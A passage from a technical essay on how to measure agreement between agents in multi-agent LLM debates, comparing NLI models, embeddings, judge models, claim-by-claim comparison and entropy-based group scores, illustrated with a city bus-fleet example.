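The NLI model did better on one measure and GPT-4o-mini on the other. On questions where the person had put every answer into one group, pairwise agreement was 0.89 for the NLI model and 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini, so paying for the larger model brought no clear improvement. But GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a current one would probably do better.

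Embeddings did surprisingly well at the strictest setting, probably because of the questions. "Africa" and "Asia" are different answers and also different subjects, so being close in subject is nearly the same as making the same claim. The answers also contain nothing to negate and few quantities to confuse. Even here, loosening the distance threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 ruined the result, and a builder has no obvious way to know the right threshold before labelling some answers. McCabe and colleagues had only one annotator, so the small gaps near the top of the table are weak evidence of real differences.

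The typical error of two-way entailment is a missed match, as with the long and short answers about Paris. Kaur and colleagues, whose relaxed version accepts entailment in either direction, take the higher of the two entailment scores:

$$p_{ij} = \max\big(p(s_i \vdash s_j),\; p(s_j \vdash s_i)\big).$$

Kaur and colleagues then average this score over all the answers already in a group before adding a new one. On CoQA and TriviaQA, the relaxed method was slightly better at identifying which of a model's answers to trust. The accuracy of the answers that remain as the least certain ones are discarded, averaged over two models, rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points, depending on the dataset and grading method. This is weak support for relaxing the test, because the gains are small and they changed the grouping procedure at the same time. They also never checked the pairwise verdicts against human labels.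 The relaxed test passes vague answers too easily, so it would probably do more harm in a debate, where agents can drift towards vagueness, than on trivia questions.

Keeping one-way entailment and contradiction as separate labels is more useful than combining them into "not equivalent", because they call for different responses in the next round. One-way entailment only suggests that one answer is more specific or lacks a condition, while a contradiction means that the agents disagree about something.

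Two-way NLI is a sensible default for comparing single-sentence factual claims, especially when there are many pairs. It has no setting for rules such as "ignore conditions" or "allow 5 points", so a builder who needs such a rule must either rewrite the claims before comparing them or use a judge model.

### A judge model

A judge model reads the question and the answers and follows written instructions about what counts as agreement. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used one to decide when a debate had reached consensus. They instructed the judge to be strict, but to count aliases, abbreviations, spelling variants and equivalent phrasings as the same answer. The judge must reject consensus if any answer names a different entity, gives a different date or number, differs meaningfully in some other way, or only partly overlaps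 with another. It returns yes or no, and if yes, it also returns the shortest clean version of the shared answer.

This is a good starting prompt, but it is unclear how often the judge was right. In 3,211 multi-round debates that ended with a wrong answer, Pitre and colleagues found 55 (1.7%) in which the group treated distinct answers as equivalent. In another 153 (4.8%), the agents appeared to agree but had never resolved a conflict. These figures are not error rates for the judge, because they describe the behaviour of the whole group, cover only failed debates, and don't count cases where the judge wrongly refused consensus. Most of the agents' answers were also short phrases, option letters or numbers, for which a strict prompt is easy to follow.

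#### The prompt sets the standard

Other researchers give their judges instructions that differ enough to reverse a verdict. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives its judge worked examples, one of which says that "She bought a red car yesterday" and "She bought a car yesterday" are not equivalent. *Setoka* (2026) has its judge give a score from 0 to 1, with 0.7 to 0.9 for an answer that adds harmless detail. The two car sentences could count as a match on that scale, depending on whether the judge classes the colour as harmless and where the builder sets the threshold.

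The treatment of numbers is also inconsistent. For science problems, *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses a prompt that accepts rounding to one decimal place, so 6.69 matches 6.7, but nothing looser. By that standard, the bus agents' 65% and two thirds are different answers. A builder who copies a prompt from a paper also copies its tolerance, perhaps without noticing.

*CorpusQA* (2026) adds an instruction that the judge must compare the two answers without trying to solve the problem. A debate needs this instruction more than most benchmarks do. If two agents both answer 560 gems when the true total is 595, they agree, but a judge that works out the total itself may report that they disagree.

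#### How accurate judges are with a reference answer

Most of the evidence on judges comes from grading, where the judge compares a free-form answer with a reference. Bulian and colleagues framed the task this way in 2022, asking whether one answer could replace the other. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tested newer models on it. The study compared human grades with several automatic methods on free-form answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two hard sets of exam questions. Recent language models given the reference answer, even small ones, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Judges without the reference agreed poorly with people.

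Later checks gave similar results. For *SciEGQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific documents, the majority vote of several judge models matched human reviewers' decisions on 184 of 200 answers (92%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as Fleiss' kappa does, was 0.80. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro grade 850 free-form answers to questions about the news. All three gave the same verdict on 94.7% of the answers. Models can make the same mistakes, so this agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were correct. It does suggest that the choice between strong judges matters little when the rubric is clear and the answers are short.

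The size of the judge may not matter much either. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* compared a judge with 4 billion parameters to one with 235 billion from the same family and found an average difference of 1.4% in accuracy. The small judge was usually stricter and tended to reject rewordings that were less obvious, so in a debate it would more often miss an agreement and let the debate continue.

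#### What changes when there is no reference

A judge of agreement only has to compare two texts, and one agent's answer can serve as the reference. The judges that did poorly without a reference had to decide whether an answer was correct, which requires knowing the subject. Their results therefore don't show that judges can't compare two agents' answers.

A debate has no reference as good as a benchmark's answer key. Whoever writes the key makes each entry short, complete and unambiguous, so the judge has to interpret only the answer being graded. When comparing two agents' recommendations, the judge must interpret both and decide which parts of each state the claim. Studies of grading don't measure how well judges do that.

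*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, includes a closer test. A judge reads a list of five answers, none of them a reference answer, and gives the list a score based on how the answers group by meaning. Two experts scored 100 of these lists and settled their differences by discussion. The judge matched their score exactly on 66% of the lists and came within one point on 91%.

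This is much lower than 92%, but the two figures can't be compared directly because five answers make ten pairs, and one misjudged pair can make the score wrong. If the errors were independent, a judge that got 96% of pairs right would get all ten right only $0.96^{10} \approx 66\%$ of the time. The judge could therefore still be very good at pairs. But small pairwise error rates add up quickly, which makes its verdict on a whole group less reliable.

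*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports higher figures for another comparison without a reference. Five annotators checked 1,072 pairs of reworded benchmark questions that an automatic check had accepted as equivalent, and agreed with it on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. Because the annotators saw only accepted pairs, these figures show how often the check accepted false matches, but not how many good pairs it rejected. The texts were also questions, which contained no hedging or argument.

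#### Order and self-preference

A judge's verdict can depend on which answer it reads first. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a grading method that runs the judge twice with the texts in different orders. Each run gives a score $S_i$ of 0, 2 or 4, for no alignment, partial alignment and exact alignment, and the final score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_1}{4} + \frac{S_2}{4}\right).$$

Averaging the verdicts from both orders makes sense for scoring a benchmark, where random errors cancel over thousands of items, but it is a poor way to decide whether to stop one debate. The average is 0.5 both when the judge finds partial alignment in each order and when it returns "exact" in one order and "none" in the other. The program should distinguish these cases, because the judge's verdict is unstable in the second. It is better to require the same verdict in both orders and mark the pair as unresolved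 otherwise.

A judge may also favour text from its own model. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* uses each model to judge its own answers and calls this "a known limitation", so it also rescores the answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check whether its comparisons hold up. When a judge compares two claims, the greater risk is that it will read one agent more charitably than the other, filling in a condition that the agent left out. In a multi-model debate, the simplest precaution is to use a judge model that isn't taking part. I know of no good estimate of the size of either effect when judging equivalence, so a builder should measure both on a sample of real pairs of claims.

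A judge is the method to choose when the rule has exceptions, tolerances or conditions, because it is the only one of the four that can take the rule as input. It is also the slowest, with two calls for each pair if the program checks both orders. With three agents, that is six calls a round, a small addition to the debate itself.

### The bus answers under all four methods

In round 2, A answers "Yes in principle; about two thirds by 2030 is realistic if the grid connection is upgraded", and B answers "No. Convert the short routes, about 65% of the fleet, by 2030". These answers agree under the budget rule but not under the contract rule.

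The word scores below are real calculations, made after removing punctuation and articles. Nobody ran the models for the other results, which illustrate what the evidence above makes plausible.

| Method | Result for A and B | Status | Budget rule | Contract rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Different | Computed | Wrong | Right |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.24 | Computed | Wrong | Right |
| Cosine similarity, threshold 0.90 | 0.84 | Illustrative | Wrong | Right |
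| NLI in both directions | Contradiction | Illustrative | Wrong | Right |
| Judge with the strict consensus prompt | No consensus | Illustrative | Wrong | Right |
| Judge with the budget rule in its prompt | Agree | Illustrative | Right | Not applicable |
| Judge with the contract rule in its prompt | Disagree | Illustrative | Not applicable | Right |

The methods that need less compute seem to do well under the contract rule, but they are right by luck. The strings differ for reasons unrelated to the grid upgrade, and the NLI model's output would most likely depend on "Yes" and "No". Other pairs show the problem with word overlap. B and C agree under both rules and have an F1 of 0.67. If B's answer said 15% instead of 65%, the altered answer and the original would have an F1 of 0.90. Any threshold that counts B and C as agreeing would therefore also count B as agreeing with the altered answer,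 which plans for less than a quarter as many buses.

The strict consensus prompt is unsuitable for the finance officer for a different reason. It works as intended and returns no consensus because the answers overlap only in part, but the budget rule is less strict than the prompt.

The finance officer can avoid most of this by changing what the agents write. If each agent must end with a line giving one percentage, the program can check that 67 and 65 differ by less than 5 points without using a model. The procurement officer can require the same line and a second one for conditions, where "none" is a permitted entry. The program compares the percentages first. If they are too far apart, the agents disagree and the conditions don't need to be compared. If they match, a judge compares the two conditions in both orders, with the contract rule in its prompt. If the judge's verdicts conflict,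 the program can send both agents a question about the grid upgrade in the next round.

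## Comparing long answers claim by claim

Asking each agent for one percentage and one line of conditions works if that is all the city wants. If the city asks for a full conversion plan, each agent will write a page or more about routes, chargers, drivers and money. Two plans might propose the same number of buses but put the chargers in different places, and each might cover topics that the other omits. A single verdict of "agree" or "disagree" would hide either the disagreement about chargers or the agreement on buses.

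An NLI model's neutral label is nearly uninformative for long texts, because two texts labeled neutral could agree on nine points out of ten or on none. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), 86% to 90% of the comparisons between a model's answer and a reference summary were neutral.

The alternative is to compare the plans claim by claim. A program

1. splits each answer into claims,
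2. rewrites each claim so that it makes sense without the rest of the answer (decontextualisation),
3. looks in the other answer for a counterpart, meaning a claim about the same point,
4. labels each claim as matched, contradicted or without a counterpart,
5. weights the results by how much each claim matters to the question.

An NLI model or a judge can compare the pairs as it would two short answers, but the other steps introduce their own errors.

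### Splitting an answer

Researchers developed this kind of splitting to check facts. *FActScore* (2023) breaks a model's answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and counts how many of them a reference source supports. If $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the set of atomic facts in answer $y$ and $\mathcal{C}$ is the source, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{|\{a \in \mathcal{A}_y : \mathcal{C} \text{ supports } a\}|}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}.$$

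If another agent's answer replaces the source, the formula gives the share of one agent's claims that the other's answer supports. It counts only the claims in $y$, so it misses anything the other answer adds. It also weights every fact equally, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025) states explicitly. Equal weighting is easier to accept for a biography than for a bus plan, where the number of buses matters more than the brand of charger.

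Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) introduced a more selective splitter, Claimify, in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. It uses a language model to drop any sentence, or part of one, that states no verifiable fact. It then looks for ambiguity, such as a "they" that could refer to two groups, and discards the sentence if the context doesn't resolve it. Finally, it divides what remains into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other splitters on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using the same GPT-4o model for all four. One of the three, SAFE, builds on FActScore's prompt.

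| Splitter | Claims checked | Claims that the source text entails | Verifiable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |

DnD produced nearly four times as many claims as VeriScore, but about one in nine of DnD's claims didn't follow from the text. VeriScore's claims were almost all faithful, but they left out over two fifths of the details. GPT-4o made these judgments too. On a sample of 80 claims, its entailment verdicts differed from the researchers' on only 5, whereas an NLI model's differed on 12 or 32, depending on how they set it up. A judge model is therefore probably a better choice than an NLI model for checking a splitter automatically.

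Claimify would need changes before it could split the bus plans. Metropolitansky and Larson treat recommendations as unverifiable, so Claimify could discard "Convert two thirds of the fleet by 2030", the claim the city cares about most. For a debate, its first stage should keep anything relevant to the question, including recommendations.

More recent checks by hand also found few errors. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) examined 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated its source, and the model had missed three other claims. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 segments, including five in which the meaning had shifted slightly. Correcting the 11 changed the scores by only 0.07 on average. Such shifts can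 have little effect on an average over many segments, but a debate may depend on a single pair of claims, and a slight change of meaning could turn a match into a contradiction.

### Making each claim stand alone

A claim extracted from a longer text can make sense by itself and still lack important context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulations. A system that splits text into claims might extract "John Smith supports government regulations", and a fact-checker might then reject that claim because Smith opposes regulating AI.

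They therefore add all the missing context to a claim, search for evidence with and without that context, and check whether the verdict changes. The verdict stayed the same for about 80% of the claims from each splitter. When Bouchard and colleagues read their 410 claims without running such a test, they found only 13 that needed the surrounding text. The two studies used different answers, but the gap suggests that people miss many of these problems when they only read the claims. The equivalent test for a debate is to add the missing context to both claims and check whether the label on the pair changes.

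Adding context can also make claims appear to agree when they don't. If B writes "65% of the fleet" and the program rewrites it as "65% of the city's 200 buses", the rewrite excludes reserve buses that B may have meant to count. Claimify puts inferred text in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that readers can see what the author didn't write. It drops sentences whose meaning it can't determine. That makes sense for a finished text, but in a debate the program can ask the agent which buses it meant.

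### Finding the counterpart

The number of possible claim pairs grows quickly with the length of the texts. In *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted claims in English from English Wikipedia biographies of women and from their French, Chinese or Azerbaijani versions, then compared them. The English biographies averaged 31 claims and the others 89, which makes about 2,760 pairs for two biographies of average length. For each claim from the non-English biography, their program keeps at most the five closest claims from the English one by embedding, and only those with a cosine similarity above 0.7. A judge model then labels each of the remaining pairs, at most about 450, as aligned, contradicted or not relevant.

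Contradicted pairs had an average similarity of 0.885, within the range of averages for the different kinds of aligned pair (0.843 to 0.960), so the filter passes contradictions on to the judge. The judge, a 9-billion-parameter model, averaged 95.5% across the three labels. Song and colleagues made most of the test pairs by having GPT-5.1 alter matching claims in controlled ways, so real pairs may well be harder to label.

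Asking a model to do all of this in one step works much less well. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, gave 14 open models two full texts, such as two news reports of one event or two reviews of one paper, and asked for every overlapping pair, every conflicting pair and everything found in only one text. They scored the results with F1, which falls when a model extracts wrong items or misses right ones. The best model scored 61% on overlaps and 49% on conflicts, but over 75% on unique material. Even small models did much better when they were given the relevant pair and only had to name the relation, so the main difficulty is finding the pairs. Other models wrote the answer key, although people agreed with 83% to 96% of the entries they checked. The tested models had at most 35 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably do better, but the results are still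 a good reason to find the pairs in a separate step.

A program can also pair claims that don't belong together. *Privacy Washing* (2026), a study of contradictions in privacy policies, describes an NLI model that gave a contradiction score of 0.9999 to two statements from American Airlines. One was a promise to keep personal information only as long as necessary, and the other described shredding paper documents. Three judge models all rejected the contradiction, as they did for 562 pairs that the NLI model had scored above 0.95. It helps to ask a judge whether two claims address the same point before asking whether they conflict.

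People and models can also disagree about whether an answer covers a claim in the reference. In a case from *LongRecall* (2025), the reference answer said that certain workers might be unable to claim compensation for dismissal because of their illegal status. A model's answer said that the Labour Relations Act covers only legal employment. Judge models accepted this as covering the reference claim, but human evaluators wanted a more explicit statement.

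### Comparing claims across several answers

Some methods estimate which claims are true by comparing several answers at once, usually samples from one model. In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) split five sampled answers into claims and merge these into one list without duplicates. They link each claim to every answer that entails it, which forms a network. The simplest score for a claim is the share of answers linked to it. Their preferred score, closeness centrality, is higher for claims that are fewer links away, on average, from the other claims and answers, so appearing in the same answers as common claims raises a claim's score.

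They used AUROC to measure how well each score separates true claims from false ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing. For biographies by GPT-4, closeness raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.84. Bouchard and colleagues later tested both approaches with five newer models, ten samples per question and two sets of questions. A simple average of entailment scores was never more than 0.01 behind the best method, so the network seems to add little. The average also takes fairly little computation. Comparing 25 claims with ten whole answers takes 250 NLI comparisons, while comparing them with every claim in those answers takes about 6,250, which Bouchard and colleagues considered too many to run.

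They also tried three ways of scoring a claim against an answer, which differ mainly in how they score an answer that doesn't address the claim. Here $p_e$ and $p_c$ are the NLI model's probabilities that the answer entails the claim and that it contradicts it. The AUROC figures are for biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Score | If the answer doesn't mention the claim | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| $p_e$ | Counts against the claim | 0.79 |
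| $1-p_c$ | Counts in its favour | 0.72 |
| $p_e/(p_e+p_c)$ | Mostly ignored | 0.77 |

Treating a claim's absence from other answers as evidence against it worked best for all five models on both sets of questions. This makes sense if a model that invents a fact seldom invents the same one twice. In a debate, however, different agents may choose different topics, so leaving out a claim doesn't necessarily mean disagreeing with it.

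### Four percentages for the same two plans

Suppose A's plan makes 10 claims and B's makes 14. Six of A's claims match six of B's, and another contradicts one of B's. That leaves three of A's claims and seven of B's without a counterpart. The agreement score depends on which total we divide the number of matches by.

| Divide the 6 matches by | Agreement | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| A's 10 claims | 60% | The city plans to adopt A's plan and wants to know how much of it B also proposes |
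| B's 14 claims | 43% | The same, for B's plan |
| All 18 distinct claims (10 + 14 − 6) | 33% | The city plans to merge the plans and wants to know how much both agents stated |
| The 7 points on which both take a position (6 + 1) | 86% | The city wants to know whether the agents disagree about what they both discuss |

The first three figures depend heavily on length. If every claim in an average English biography from Song and colleagues matched one in the other biography, the two would agree on 100% of the English claims but only 35% of the other biography's. In the texts that Hossain and Karmaker collected, an average pair has about 8 overlaps, 2 conflicts and 39 clauses found in only one text. That is about 16% agreement over everything in the two texts, and 79% over the points both cover.

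The last figure is the most relevant for deciding whether to stop a debate, because a low score means that the agents contradict each other. But two long plans that share a single claim and otherwise discuss different things would score 100%. The program should always report the number of shared points with the percentage, and list the contradictions.

Weighting claims by importance can also change the score. If the six matches are background facts, such as the current size of the fleet, and the contradiction is about where to put the chargers, 86% is badly misleading. Giving the contradiction six times the weight of each match lowers the score to 50%. Such weights are hard to justify precisely, so it may be simpler for the officials to list in advance the points that must match, and not to stop the debate while the answers contradict each other on any of them. *EdgeJury* (2026), a system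 that combines answers from several small models, has a stricter rule, which marks a claim as contradicted if even one model's answer contradicts it, however many support it.

### How finely to split

All four percentages also depend on how finely the program splits the answers into claims. Suppose that in the contradictory pair, A's sentence is "Convert 130 buses by 2030, start with the short routes, and charge them at the depot", and B's is the same except that it ends "at the terminals". If the program treats each sentence as one claim, it finds one contradiction. If it splits each into three claims, it finds two matches and one contradiction. Although the plans haven't changed, agreement rises from 60% to 67% of A's claims, from 43% to 50% of B's, from 33% to 40% of all distinct claims, and from 86% to 89% of the shared points.

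Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into a claim about each state, but one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Trivial claims like these would match in almost any two answers and raise the measured agreement.

Splitting too little can also cause errors. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model tends to accept all of a complex, unsplit statement on evidence for only part of it. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that splitting changes the results of fact-checking without reliably improving them. A builder should split every agent's answers to the same level in every round, because otherwise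 the score may change when no agent has changed its position.

If a program splits the grid condition off A's claim, it will match the remainder with B's 65% and may report an agreement that the contract rule forbids. One safeguard is to store each basic fact with its qualifiers, as *TriQua* (2026) does. Another, from *The Warrant Gap* (2026), is to have a model check each small fact a second time with the full original claim in view. In a debate, the judge can likewise read the sentence that each claim came from.

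### What an omission means

If B's plan doesn't mention one of A's claims, B may accept it but omit it as too obvious, reject it without saying so, or never have considered it. We can't tell which from the text. EdgeJury labels a claim as consistent only if at least three models' answers support it and none contradicts it, so a claim that most answers omit comes out as "uncertain". That label is sensible but doesn't help anyone decide what to do next.

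The remedy is to ask the other agent whether it accepts each unmatched claim. For the two plans above, that means three questions to B and seven to A. Suppose the agents accept five of the claims, reject three and have no view on two. Both agents now have a position on 15 points. They agree on 11 of them, or 73%, and disagree on four, whereas the program had counted only one dispute.

Ten extra calls are manageable, but the number grows quickly. If three agents each make ten claims that nobody else makes, sending every claim to the other two agents takes 60 calls, compared with three for an ordinary round. Putting all the questions for one agent into a single prompt takes fewer calls, but the agent's earlier replies may then influence its later ones. It is better to ask only about claims that could change the decision.

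The more serious problem is that a question can prompt an agent to agree, even before the other agents exert any social pressure. Bouchard and colleagues discuss the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. Asking "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" avoids suggesting the answer, as "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" does, but she is also a comedian and a writer, so two agents could give different answers and both be right. In their experiments, the best scores based on questions about single claims reached an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.65, compared with 0.67 to 0.79 for checking the claims against whole answers.

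A program can reduce the risk by asking an open question first. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the program can ask the agent to choose between the claim, its opposite, and "no view". It should put the claim and its opposite in random order and not name the agent that made the claim. Asking again in a fresh conversation with the order reversed would expose an agent that picks whichever option comes first. None of these studies tested such precautions in a debate.

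Even an honest reply may not match what the agent would write in a plan. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model gets the same fact right in a short answer and in a long one. Its score counts two wrong answers as aligned even if they differ, so a high score wouldn't show that the model makes the same claim both times. The program should therefore record a claim as "accepted when asked", separately from claims both agents made unprompted.

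### Asking about the grid

In the bus debate, B and C don't mention the grid upgrade, which the contract rule counts as "no condition". Asking them about it directly can replace that default with an answer. They had at least seen the condition, because they read A's first answer, which included it, before repeating their own.

The program can first send B and C an open question: "What, if anything, has to happen before the city can safely commit to this plan?" If B names the grid upgrade, its advice has the same condition as A's, but its earlier answer left that out. If B doesn't name it, the program sends a narrower question: "If the grid connection is not upgraded, should the city still convert about 65% of the fleet by 2030, convert fewer buses, or do you have no view?" If B answers "fewer", its advice also depends on the upgrade. If it answers "still 65%", its advice is unconditional,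 and the next round can focus on that disagreement. If it has no view, the city should ask an engineer.

A should also be asked the narrower question, because its answer, read strictly, covers only what is realistic if the upgrade happens, not what the city should do otherwise. If A would recommend two thirds whether or not the upgrade happens, the condition was never in dispute.

This takes three to five calls, one for A and one or two each for B and C. If all three agents make their advice depend on the upgrade, they agree under the contract rule. If B accepted the condition only in reply to the narrower question, the log should record that, because that question had mentioned the grid.

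## Turning pairwise comparisons into a score for the group

Comparing answers in pairs produces three verdicts for three agents and ten for five, which the program must combine into one result for the group. This is easy when every pair matches or none does. When only some pairs match, the program needs a measure of how divided the agents are. The best known is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings.

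### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to tell whether a single model is unsure of its answer. Their program

1. asks the model the same question several times, usually ten,
2. puts answers that entail each other in the same group,
3. adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in each group,
4. computes the entropy of the groups' shares.

With $p_c$ for the share of group $c$, the entropy is

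$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

The entropy is zero if all the answers fall in one group, and it rises as they spread more evenly over more groups. In one of their examples, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if these count as three different answers, and 0.33 nats if the two Paris answers are grouped together.

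The third step needs probabilities that companies often don't release. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore tested a version that uses counts, so that a group's share is simply the fraction of the answers in it. If five answers split 3-1-1, then

$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95,$$

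and the maximum, when all five differ, is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$.

Semantic entropy was designed to predict wrong answers, and it does so fairly well. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. The count-based version did about as well as semantic entropy. But a debate needs a measure of how divided the agents are, and these results don't show how well the score measures that.

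With only a few agents, the count-based version is a coarse gauge:

| Agents | Split | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | All agree | 0 |
| 3 | 2-1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | All differ | 1.10 |
| 5 | All agree | 0 |
| 5 | 4-1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3-2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 3-1-1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2-2-1 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 2-1-1-1 | 1.33 |
| 5 | All differ | 1.61 |

With three agents, the entropy can take only three values, one for each possible number of groups, so it adds no information beyond that number. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 give the same stopping rule for a three-agent debate, because both require all three agents to agree.

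With five agents, the ranking of the splits becomes debatable. A 3-2 split scores lower than a 3-1-1 split, although two agents who share an objection may deserve more attention than two whose answers match no one else's. Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the groups are. With three agents, recommendations of 65%, 65% and 75% of the fleet get the same score, 0.64, as recommendations of 65%, 65% and 10%.

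### When the answers come from different models

In a multi-model debate, the program usually can't weight answers by their probabilities. Even when every provider releases the probabilities, they aren't comparable, because models divide text into different tokens and some vary their wording more than others. A model that always phrases its answer the same way would get extra weight for its style. Counting each agent once is simpler, but the score then describes this panel and no longer estimates how unsure any one model is.

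The program can get a finer score by asking each agent several times. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, call the result consortium entropy. They draw $N$ answers, divided evenly among the models, and pool them before computing the entropy:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m} n_{m,c},$$

where $n_{m,c}$ is the number of model $m$'s answers in group $c$. One model can give the same wrong answer 40 times and look certain, but other models are less likely to share the mistake.

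Consortium entropy was tested on 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models. Each team gave about 40 answers per question, as did each single model used for comparison. In 92% of teams, consortium entropy separated right from wrong answers better than the team's best member did, though the average gain in AUROC was only 1.8%. The gain over the team's median member was 5.6%. All the tasks had option letters or mathematical answers, which a program could match exactly, so the results don't show how well pooling works when the grouping is unreliable.

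Pooling also hides who disagrees with whom. Suppose A answers "65%" 20 times and B answers "15%" 20 times. The pooled entropy is 0.69, the same as if each agent had given each answer 10 times, even though A and B would then be equally unsure and not in disagreement. The program can separate the two cases by subtracting the average of the agents' own entropies from the pooled entropy. The result is 0.69 in the first case and 0 in the second.

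A program can also learn to interpret patterns of agreement. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) had three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from four benchmarks. The program measured how similar each answer was to the others, grouped the answers by embedding, and recorded the share in the largest group. It gave these and other figures, such as each model's past accuracy, to a smaller model trained to pick the correct answer. The best version was 4.6 points more accurate than the strongest single model and 8.1 points more accurate than majority voting.

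Those two gains imply that majority voting did 3.5 points worse than using the strongest model alone, so two agents outvoting a third isn't always a good sign. But the trained system needs a few thousand questions with known answers, which a city debating its bus fleet doesn't have. It also picks a winner even if the agents disagree completely.

### The order of the answers can change the score

All these scores depend on sorting answers into groups, although Kallem's system also uses other information. Kuhn and colleagues use a greedy procedure, which places each answer in turn and never moves it afterward. It compares a new answer with the first member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Checking just the first member is safe only if matching is transitive, and a tolerance or a classifier's mistakes can break transitivity. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that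 their groups might depend on the order of comparison, though they noticed no problem in their own data.

The bus debate could easily have this problem. In the earlier case, the answers were 60%, 65% and 70%, and the tolerance was 5 points. If the program starts with 65%, both other answers join its group, so the entropy is 0. If it starts with 60%, then 65% can join but 70% can't, which makes two groups and an entropy of 0.64. Starting with 70% also gives two groups, but 60% is the answer left on its own. The order of the agents in a configuration file could therefore decide whether the debate ends.

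The usual fix is to test every pair, link the answers that match, and treat all answers connected by a chain of links as one group. *VISTA* (2026) does this, linking two answers when each entails the other. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) groups answers the same way using a judge model's verdicts, because those verdicts may not be transitive.

The order then stops mattering, but 60%, 65% and 70% always form one group. So do 60%, 65%, 70%, 75% and 80%, even though the ends of the chain are 20 points apart. Researchers who use chaining sometimes add a safeguard against groups like this. *HEDGE* (2025) filters out contradictions when it merges answers. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) lets a claim join a group if it matches any one member, then runs another clustering step to break up the larger groups.

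A debate can avoid the problem by requiring every pair to match, as the budget rule does for the buses. The program then doesn't need groups to decide whether everyone agrees. For example, 60%, 65% and 70% fail because 60% and 70% are too far apart. To describe partial agreement, the program can report the share of pairs that match, which doesn't depend on order. In this example, two of the three pairs match.

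### Small errors add up

Requiring every pair to match makes the result more sensitive to mistakes in the comparisons. If each comparison is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all three comparisons among three agents are right 86% of the time, and all ten among five agents are right only 60% of the time. To get all ten right 95% of the time, each comparison would need to be about 99.5% accurate.

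The effect of wrong verdicts depends on how the program combines them with the others. The table gives the chance that the program wrongly reports agreement or disagreement if the verdict on each pair independently has a 5% chance of being wrong.

| True situation | Every pair must match | A chain of matches is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents agree | 14% | 0.7% |
| 3 agents split 2-1 | 0.2% | 9% |
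| 5 agents agree | 40% | Under 0.01% |
| 5 agents split 3-2 | Under 0.01% | 25% |

Requiring every pair to match leads mostly to missed stops, because one mistaken "different" keeps the debate going. If the program accepts a chain of matches instead, one mistaken "same" can merge two groups that disagree, so most of its errors are false stops. For the city's contract, where a false stop is the worse mistake, requiring every pair to match is better. The program can reduce missed stops by having a second judge check the pairs that failed, which adds at most three comparisons when there are three agents.

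In practice, errors are correlated. If B words its answer oddly, the comparison method may misjudge every pair that includes B. This clustering makes it more likely that all the verdicts in a given round are right, but when there are errors, several tend to occur together. A second judge built on the same model might repeat the mistake, so it helps to base the second judge on a different model.

### Scores that don't need groups

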